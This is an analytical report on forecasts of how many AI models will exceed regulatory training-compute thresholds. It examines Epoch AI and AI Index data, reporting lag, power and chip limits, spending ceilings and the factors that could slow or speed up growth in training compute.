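Stanford HAI has published two sets of national figures for 2025. The chapter lists 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's web page about the chapter lists 59 and 35. The chapter's figures fit its total of 95 models better. The web page's figures add up to 94, which would leave one model for the rest of the world, yet South Korea alone had five. The web page's figures could be right only if quite a few models were counted for more than one country, or if the figures came from a different version of the data.

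The 18% annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario is for models with a known compute figure, so the 12% for all notable models is the fairer comparison. The number of notable models fell by 3%, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. Growth of 12% would have taken it to 110, and growth of 18% to 116.

Epoch also extrapolated a total of 88 notable models for 2025. That total isn't comparable to the AI Index's 95, because Epoch's series includes only base models. For 2023, Epoch's series had 70 models, while the AI Index has 119.

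Reporting lag could explain much of the shortfall. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the end of the year, and warns that yearly totals change as Epoch adds older models. Only one of the 95 models from 2025 came from academia, whose models often have to wait for citations, while 87 came from industry. (Industry's share has also been rising for years, so the lag can't be the whole reason for that imbalance.)

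The timing of the decline is also a sign of missing entries, because the decline starts later in newer data. It began after 2021 in the data behind Epoch's projection but after 2023 in the AI Index. This comparison is only suggestive, since the AI Index also includes models without a compute figure.

There is some evidence that the slowdown is real. By February 2026, Epoch had had more than a year to add models from 2024, and that year's total was still 18% below 2023's. However, Epoch's stricter criteria, which were in place by June 2026, could have lowered recent counts if it had already begun to apply them. Growth would also have been 12% if only 15 models from 2025 were missing, and 18% if 21 were, and both numbers are plausible for a copy made so early. It would be premature to say that growth has stopped.

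If the yearly number of models with a known compute figure has stopped growing, the long-range projections are too high. If it stayed at the 61 that Epoch expected for 2025, the total for 2025 through 2029 would be 305 instead of about 435, or 30% lower. The count above 10^26 FLOP would fall by more than 30%, because most of the missing models would be from later years, when a larger share of models exceed the threshold. It would fall by no more than about half, because even in 2029 there would be about half as many models as projected. Epoch's median projection of 235 models above the threshold would therefore drop to somewhere between 120 and 165, still well above the 61 in its conservative scenario.

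### A more concentrated frontier

Stanford HAI also finds that a small number of organisations increasingly dominate the frontier. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. These release counts don't directly show how developers divided their compute. For instance, it is very unlikely that each of OpenAI's 19 models had its own large initial training run.

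The concentration of training among a few developers matters for the near-term counts above 10^26 FLOP, which depend mostly on the number of models near the frontier. Kumar and Manning cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral, newcomers that had already joined the established developers, as evidence that more companies would train at the largest scale. Of these three, only xAI has a known model above 10^26 FLOP. The largest Mistral and Inflection models on Epoch's list are at 2.1 × 10^25 and about 10^25 FLOP, respectively. All the known models above 10^26 FLOP come from xAI and OpenAI, plus Anthropic if Claude Opus 4 counts.

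This is weak evidence that the frontier had fewer competitors in 2025 than Kumar and Manning assumed. Other companies, most obviously Google, may have trained models of that size without revealing it.

### Why there are fewer compute estimates

According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without those details, neither usual method of estimating training compute works directly. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and 45 were available only through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy.

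The AI Index reports that training compute has kept rising and suggests that outsiders can still estimate it independently. But it describes recent comparisons between American and Chinese models as uncertain, because the American developers haven't reported their figures. The gaps in Epoch's table suggest that independent estimates have become much harder to make than the AI Index implies.

The models without compute estimates are also not a random sample. Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters tend to publish enough about training to estimate the compute used. Epoch has estimates for several such models from late 2025 and early 2026, and those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai range from 4.2 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the EU's threshold. The models without estimates are the most likely to be far above it. A new trend fitted only to the 2025 and 2026 models with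 estimates would therefore probably underestimate how fast compute has grown.

Epoch's newer table also lacks compute figures for six models that have one in its list of 33, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. This affects an input to the 2025 projections, because Kumar and Manning used GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of 2024. It makes little difference, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, also from 2024, has the same figure, which Epoch could calculate from published details.

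### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When developers publish too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to estimate the compute needed for the model's score, then takes the median across all available benchmarks. Better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

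Epoch tested this method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

An error of that size can easily move a model across a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for a model that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was 2.0 × 10^25. In the seven individual results Epoch reports, two models ended up on the wrong side of 10^25, both because the estimate was too high.

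This has a limited effect on the list of 33 models, because only seven of the figures come mainly from benchmark scores. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 has roughly a 30% chance of really being below 10^25, and one estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 has less than a 10% chance. Adding up the chances for all seven gives about one model that shouldn't be on the list. Some of the 22 models that Epoch left off may belong on it, which would at least partly offset this error.

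Only a few known models are above 10^26 FLOP, so a single error matters much more at that threshold. The list of 33 puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its benchmark scores. Epoch's newer table puts it at 3.8 × 10^26, about six times higher. The revision moved GPT-4.5 across the threshold and raised the known count for the end of 2025, excluding Claude Opus 4, from two to three. If the newer figure is right, the original error was also outside the 90% range from Epoch's test.

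Benchmark scores are even less informative about the training compute of reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer a question. The extra computation raises their scores without a matching increase in training compute, so Epoch doesn't use the method for them. Most of the leading models since 2025 are reasoning models, so the fallback method is unavailable for the models where it is now needed.

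Capability scores can be a very misleading guide to how much compute a model was trained with. In the newer table, GPT-4.5 used about 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, but it scores 138 to DeepSeek's 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Better algorithms add to the problem each year. A new model might, for example, match the scores of year-old models that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates of how much algorithms improve in a year range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3, so the new model might have used anything from 5.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It could be on either side of the EU's threshold, even if the curves fitted the older models perfectly.

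### When has a projection failed?

A count with missing models is a minimum, so it can show that a projection was too low but not that it was too high. The known count isn't above the top of the projected interval at any threshold, so it doesn't show that any projection was too low. If the known count is below the interval, the projection may have been too high, or the missing models may make up the difference.

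Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 is 12 to 38, but only 3 or 4 are known. This would be a clear failure if the data were complete, but they are not. For the projection to be right, at least eight such models would have to be missing from the data. That many could be missing, since several companies release new flagship models every few months, but there is no good way to tell from outside.

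Showing that the projection was too high would require a reliable upper limit on the count. Developers could provide one by disclosing which models they trained from scratch and whether each of those training runs exceeded 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They wouldn't have to reveal exact compute figures or their training methods.

The European Commission may soon be better able than Epoch to judge the projections for 10^25, because it receives notifications from providers. Its count would leave out models that aren't available in the EU and perhaps, until August 2027, some older ones. But if the Commission published just the number of notifications, that would make it much easier to judge whether 77 was a good forecast for the end of 2026.

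## Why is the evidence firmer up to 2030 than after it?

Projections of model counts up to 2030 rest on more than the past trend. Forecasters already know about many of the chips and data centres that developers will use in the next year or two, and researchers have estimated how much power, hardware and data developers could get for the rest of the decade. Those estimates stop at 2030, so later projections rest only on the trend and some judgement about how soon it must slow.

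### What forecasters can see in advance

Before training a very large model, a developer has to order chips, find a building for them and secure electricity. In the table below, the times for power equipment are US figures from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The build time for data centres comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The chip-rental company CoreWeave reported the installation time in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

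| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Installing chips after delivery | a few weeks to three months |
| Building one of the largest data centres | under two years |
| Building a gas or solar power plant | under two years |
| Getting a large transformer delivered | up to two years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | about five years |
| Completing a transmission line | about ten years |

Fast construction gives forecasters little warning of new data centres. If a data centre takes less than two years to build, one that opens in 2029 may still be an empty field at the end of 2026. In a table that Epoch AI published in June 2026, the last dated expansion planned for any site is in April 2028. The largest site then operating had the computing power of 760,000 H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Over that period, the largest site's computing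 power would double about every eight months, slightly slower than the seven months of the previous two years.

The planned sites are useful evidence about high thresholds. If training runs at half of peak speed, 3.7 million H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Companies are therefore already planning enough hardware to train a model above 10^28 FLOP, and Epoch's median scenario has the first such model in 2028. Meta could still split those chips among many smaller jobs, and construction could fall behind schedule.

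Orders and budgets don't extend much beyond 2030. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (a component of AI chips) that they would make until 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity is for 2027. Most other figures for future spending are extrapolations. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend of earlier quarters and projects that the largest cloud companies will invest over $1 trillion in 2027.

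A transmission line that takes ten years to complete can only help by 2030 if work on it is already well under way, so forecasters can know roughly how many new lines there will be by then. This is evidence of how fast developers could grow, but not of how fast they will. Forecasters lack even this evidence for the late 2030s, because power companies still have time to plan more lines.

### How large a training run could be in 2030

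In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. If compute kept growing about fourfold each year, the largest run would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch looked at four possible limits and assumed that one developer could use only about 10 to 40% of the available power and chips.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
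|---|---|
| Power, on a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch expects power to be the first limit developers reach, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expects chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The largest nuclear and hydroelectric plants in the US produce a few gigawatts each.

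Epoch expected US data centres to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 GW. This is just enough for the projected run, but Epoch's range for the supply is wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

The assumption that training runs will get longer now looks doubtful. Llama's run took 72 days, and Epoch later noted reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs don't get longer, the same training would need about 17 GW of power, twice the central estimate of supply. A developer might still find that much, but the 2030 target is harder to reach than it first appears.

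Chip supply looked less restrictive. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, and Epoch's central estimate was that one developer could have 100 million for training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip. Silicon wafers were plentiful, as the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production line at TSMC, the company that makes Nvidia's chips.

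Epoch estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, some 30 times more than the largest known training sets. Efficient training increases a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times more data allows 30 × 30, or 900, times more compute. Training on this text alone could therefore reach about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than the trend requires. To go further, developers would need images, video and audio, or AI-generated data.

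Communication delay limits how much computation fits into a training run of a given length. Training must finish each batch of text before starting the next, and chips spend part of that time waiting for signals from each other. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text helps very little. Distance between data centres isn't the main problem, since even an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would add only about 0.11 seconds to each update, which still allows 240 million updates in 300 days. If compute kept growing fourfold each year from 2 × 10^29 in 2030, it would reach the low end of Epoch's range for the delay limit in about two years and the high end in four and a half.

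### Whether developers will use what is available

Epoch says in its 2024 study that such large runs depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which it did not analyse in depth. Evidence that growth is feasible rules out some reasons for a slowdown, but a company with enough power and chips for a huge run may still decide that a smaller one makes more commercial sense.

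*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, predicts that training compute will keep growing four to five times a year until 2030. Epoch says that companies have already committed to the clusters needed until 2028, but it relies more on economics for the remaining years. AI companies' revenue had been growing two to three times a year, and if that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the investment. Epoch considers investment the largest uncertainty.

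The study also updates the physical limits. Extending the growth in power used for training gives about 10 GW for the largest run in 2030. A separate Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers put the largest machine at 9 GW. Epoch says runs beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by then, though developers could spread them over several sites. It also thinks developers could run out of public text before 2027, but that synthetic data can make up for it. For example, DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on trillions of tokens generated from only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

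Even *AI in 2030* is imprecise about how much compute the largest models will use in 2030. It gives the figure as 10^29 FLOP and also as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. A thousand times the compute of Grok 4, which came out two months before the report, would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP. This fivefold difference matters mainly for thresholds near the frontier.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that all of these studies are about the size of the largest run, with very little on how many notable models developers will release each year. By 2030, the number of releases matters more for the count above 10^26 than the size of the largest run does. Satellite images and order books don't show how many companies will train a notable model in 2029, so the evidence for this part of the projection is mostly extrapolation even before 2030.

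### The power check behind the model counts

The projected model counts require enough power to train every model. In the median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply the power. It added up the compute of all projected models in each year, calculated how many of the best available chips would be needed if they ran all year, and multiplied that number by the power each chip uses.

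For 2026, the median scenario needs about 1 GW and the aggressive one 5 GW. All AI data centres together had about 11 GW in 2024, so both looked achievable. For 2030, the median scenario needs around 50 GW, roughly the generating capacity of Pennsylvania, and the aggressive one needs 700 GW. Forecasts of the power available for all uses of AI in 2030 centre on 100 GW.

Epoch produced these figures after making its scenarios less ambitious. It lowered the cost of the largest cluster in the median scenario and halved the cost in the aggressive scenario, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. It still calls the aggressive scenario "plausible but unlikely", because training would have to use nearly all the power in the highest available forecast. The hardware for all models in that scenario would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of US GDP.

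The median scenario also requires half of the world's AI power for training, or 50 of 100 GW. Epoch AI has estimated elsewhere that training, experiments and running models for users each get about a third, which would give training only about 33 GW. Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest that the final training runs of released models probably get even less.

Like other errors in compute, this power shortage would have little effect on the count at 10^26 FLOP. Even if every run used only a fifth of the projected compute, the median count for 2030 would still be around 140. At 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP, the same shortage could remove most of the projected models.

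### What Epoch assumes after 2030

After 2030, Epoch AI replaces the trend in investment with much slower growth. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows by 20% a year instead of tripling, and in the aggressive scenario it grows by 30%. Epoch says power and chips will become too scarce for faster growth, and cites its power check. But that check covers only the years to 2030, so it can support a slowdown but not the specific rates of 20% and 30%, which are judgements rather than measured trends.

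If investment grows 20% a year, chip speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, and training runs stop getting longer, compute grows by a factor of 1.56 a year. A tenfold increase then takes about five years, compared with eighteen months at the historical rate. If investment kept tripling every year, compute would grow by a factor of 3.9 a year, and the largest runs in 2035 would be almost 100 times larger than with 20% investment growth.

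Suppose the largest run of 2030 uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest run of 2035 would then use nearly 2 × 10^30 FLOP with the slower growth and nearly 2 × 10^32 with the faster. If there are 11 models per order of magnitude near the frontier, as in the median scenario for 2030, about 3 new models would exceed 10^30 FLOP in 2035 with the slower growth and about 25 with the faster. Nearly every notable model would exceed 10^26 FLOP either way. The judgement about investment is therefore crucial for projecting how many models will exceed a threshold that a regulator might choose in the 2030s, but not for thresholds already in law.

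### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training runs have been one of the easier ways to increase compute. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. But a run that takes too long will produce a worse model than a run that starts later with better algorithms and chips.

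A short calculation gives the best length. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date and can't change its algorithms or hardware once training begins. A run of T years has to start T years before that date. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, the run's useful output is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because the run uses older technology. Their product is greatest when the length of the run, T, equals 1/g. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, a combined factor of 4.05. The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, which is 1.4 per year, so the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months.

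At the trend Epoch measured, runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs have settled at two months, as the reports in *AI in 2030* suggest, they have already stopped adding to growth by getting longer, well short of the limit. Either way, longer runs can't contribute much after 2030. Without them, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

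### Why leading developers can't keep outgrowing the industry

The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. That was about 38% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

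In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. If all five developers started from a combined 38% and also quadrupled their compute every year, they would need every AI chip in the world by spring 2029, or by the start of 2028 if the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year. All five are unlikely to grow that fast, but the calculation shows why the leaders' growth must soon fall towards that of the whole industry.

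The largest training run has more room to grow than the companies' total compute does. Epoch AI estimates in *AI in 2030* that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed computing power while it is under way. If the compute used for the largest run grows 1,000-fold by 2030 and installed capacity grows 2.3 times a year, or 64-fold, the run's share would rise to about 40%, unless the run lasts longer. It would reach 100% a little over a year later. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year instead, the share would be 26% in 2030 and reach 100% around 2032. No developer could get all of the world's chips, so growth would have to slow before then.

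Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new computing capacity was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only mean that customers are waiting for new chips, since Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its latest generation, Rubin. Other suppliers are expanding too. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

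Limited power supply may end even this growth before 2030. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If that total multiplies by 2.5 each year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 GW, excluding servers and cooling. If chips keep becoming 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, 780 million would draw about 190 GW, nearly double the central forecast for all AI. Either chip sales slow down, chip efficiency improves faster than before, or the world builds much more power capacity than forecasters expected.

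Individual data centres seem to be on course for now. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The site with the most computing power in spring 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had a capacity of about 1.1 GW by Epoch's estimate. If the trend continued from there, a single site would reach 10 GW around the end of 2028, early enough for the largest run that Epoch expects in 2030. However, no site in the June table is close to that size.

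### How soon spending reaches a ceiling

Developers can buy a larger share of the world's chips only while their spending grows faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. At that pace it would be spending $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in late 2029.

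Suppose no company can spend more than $1 trillion a year on compute, which is close to 1% of world output and roughly what the whole industry was investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic would reach this ceiling around the end of 2028. It would reach a $10 trillion ceiling only 20 months later, in 2030. So even without knowing exactly how much money is available, one can be fairly confident that growth this fast will end within a few years.

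Compute would keep growing after that, because a fixed budget buys more computing power as chips improve, but by a factor of about 1.3 a year instead of four. The largest training run could grow faster for a while if developers gave final runs a larger share of their compute, so a slowdown in total spending before 2030 wouldn't necessarily affect the largest run straight away.

Some signs of financial strain have already appeared. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, and in August Epoch concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But borrowing puts more pressure on AI companies to keep increasing their revenue.

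### Fast growth or a slowdown after 2030?

The best argument for continued fast growth is that AI could raise the ceiling. If AI can do much of people's work, a larger training run might pay for itself even at enormous cost. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough run can automate all work, and the best level of investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep investors interested. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

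The physical limits projected for 2030 may also loosen. Epoch's 2024 study conservatively assumed that power supply would grow only as fast as utilities and analysts forecast. Developers willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get much more power within three to five years, and by 2030 powering chips would still cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves. The US added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, so large-scale construction has a precedent. TSMC could also devote all its advanced production to AI, which by Epoch's estimate would raise the limit on chips about tenfold.

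Most of these improvements would not sustain fourfold annual growth for long. At that rate, a tenfold increase in chip supply would be used up in about 20 months. Chips could in theory become at least 50 times more efficient than those of 2025, but at 1.3 times a year that would take 15 years. Such gradual gains would support steady, slower growth for a long time but do little to keep growth at four times a year.

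*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that the slowdown will begin before 2030. It predicts that training compute will grow "3x-4x slower after 2027-2029", so that increases which have taken about six years since ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25. It also predicts that public text will run out at about the same time. If "slower" means that each tenfold increase takes three to four times as long, growth would fall from Epoch's historical rate of 4.6 times a year to about 1.5 to 1.7, which is close to Epoch's median assumption of 1.56 for the years after 2030. The prediction applies only if AI doesn't reach some crucial level of capability first, a condition much like the one in Epoch's newsletter.

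Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown between 2028 and the early 2030s therefore seems more likely than not. Epoch's choice of 2030 is reasonable, though it could easily be off by two years in either direction. Chip orders and construction sites can't be used to predict whether AI will transform the economy enough to prevent a slowdown.

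## What kinds of change could break the trend?

Shortages of power, chips and money would slow the growth of training compute gradually, and forecasters can foresee some of them. Other changes could happen with much less warning. Developers may use their chips for something other than large training runs, governments may restrict training, or a war may cut off the supply of chips. Some of these changes would lower the model count, some would raise it, and a few could lower it at the 10^26 FLOP threshold while raising it at 10^28.

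### Compute goes to something other than large runs

A company can buy more chips every year and still train smaller models. In Kumar and Manning's method, this lowers the share of total compute that goes to training. In Epoch AI's method, it lowers investment in the largest run, which covers only the cluster a developer uses for that run. Fewer models then exceed a high threshold, even if the industry has as much hardware as forecasters expected.

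By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training becoming a better use of compute. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for the first training run as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new techniques for training reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling compute for the first run, which would take far more compute.

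Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. Under the old approach, a developer might spend $200 million on the first run and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance on top of a first run that costs only $20 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. (The real GPT-4.5 probably cost more than this, since Epoch puts it slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.)

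OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch thinks it chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one are slow and expensive, it lacked enough good post-training data, and it had to move quickly because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

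Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it didn't expect post-training to remain a cheap alternative to a bigger first run. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would become $20 million after four months, as much as a $20 million first run, and $2 billion after a year. Post-training would then be most of the cost, so increasing it further would be expensive too.

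GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, almost certainly used more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI described it as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP, but the two runs can be compared by their hardware. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that Astra's run lasted 90 to 120 days. Astra's Blackwell chips are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so its run was equivalent to between 22 and 30 million H100 chip-days, which is above the highest figure for GPT-4.5.

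At half of peak speed, that is roughly 10^27 FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise the figure, and a lot of reinforcement learning would lower it, because it leaves chips idle more often. Astra also counts as a new model under Epoch's rules. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU rules require, OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. Even without a published estimate, Astra very probably belongs with the three or four known models above 10^26 FLOP.

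Epoch also expected training compute to return to its earlier rate of growth, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI's largest run grew from GPT-4.5's 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^27 in eighteen months, so it slightly less than doubled each year, whereas the long-run trend is 4.6 times a year. The next run may close some of the gap. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor.

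OpenAI could probably have trained a larger model already. Astra's chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went to running models for users. Most of the rest probably went to experiments and other research, since Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs were only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024.

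A small change in how developers divide their compute can noticeably change the model count. Suppose developers cut final training runs from 10% to 5% of their R&D compute, and every model gets half as much. With 16 new models per order of magnitude, as in Kumar and Manning's projection for 2027, about five fewer models a year would pass any given threshold near the frontier. Forecasters would have almost no warning, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips. They would see the change only when a model came out smaller than expected.

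### Who can train near the frontier

Counts at high thresholds also depend on how many developers can keep up with the leader. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, if they run at 40% of peak speed. Of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI had the least compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s. All five therefore have enough hardware to train such a model. A 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would still take nearly half of SpaceXAI's chips.

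SpaceXAI also shows how the number of competitors could fall. It trained Grok-3 and Grok 4, two of the three models whose estimated training compute is clearly above 10^26 FLOP, but it now rents out some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. If it stopped training frontier models, the world would have just as many chips but one fewer company near the frontier.

New competitors could come from outside this group, since Epoch AI thinks the top developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, but cost is the obstacle. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by the rental price. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at a quarter of peak speed, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $225 million. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, so neither company's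 full-year spending would have covered one such run.

That will change if chips keep improving. With prices falling by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same run would cost about $80 million after four years, which companies of this size could afford.

Companies behind the frontier can also copy what works, which saves on experiments. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's own models. In theory, companies that copy should be able to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Even then, copying may not raise the model count, because a company that trains on a better model's answers may need less training compute to reach its goal.

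Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a similarly mixed effect. A business that can adapt a good free model has less reason to train its own, and Epoch counts the adapted version together with the original. But developers who release their parameters often publish their methods too, which helps newcomers train models from scratch. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

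The biggest group of potential newcomers is in China, where many capable developers are short of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If American export controls loosened or Chinese chips improved quickly, several developers now just below 10^25 FLOP could pass it within a year. Chip deliveries and new buildings would give forecasters some months of warning. For now, the evidence since 2025 suggests that the frontier has fewer competitors than Kumar and Manning assumed.

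### Investment collapses or surges

Epoch's conservative scenario has investment in the largest cluster level off at $30 billion but doesn't include a fall, so a crash could be worse. If investors lost confidence and nobody would pay more than $10 billion for a cluster by 2028, that limit would still be over three times what the leading clusters cost at the start of 2025, and a dollar should buy about 2.2 times as much computing power by 2028. The largest run would use around 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 30 times the 10^26 threshold, but the first model above 10^28 FLOP would be delayed.

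At 10^26 FLOP, the damage would come mainly from companies running out of money and no longer releasing notable models. Some of it might be temporary, because the chips of bankrupt companies would still be usable and a glut would make them cheaper to rent. Halving the rental price would halve the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP, and universities or smaller companies might then train models they couldn't afford before.

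A surge in investment would raise counts, especially at 10^27 and 10^28, but probably not straight away. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, so some of the extra money would go to higher chip prices until manufacturers could expand production.

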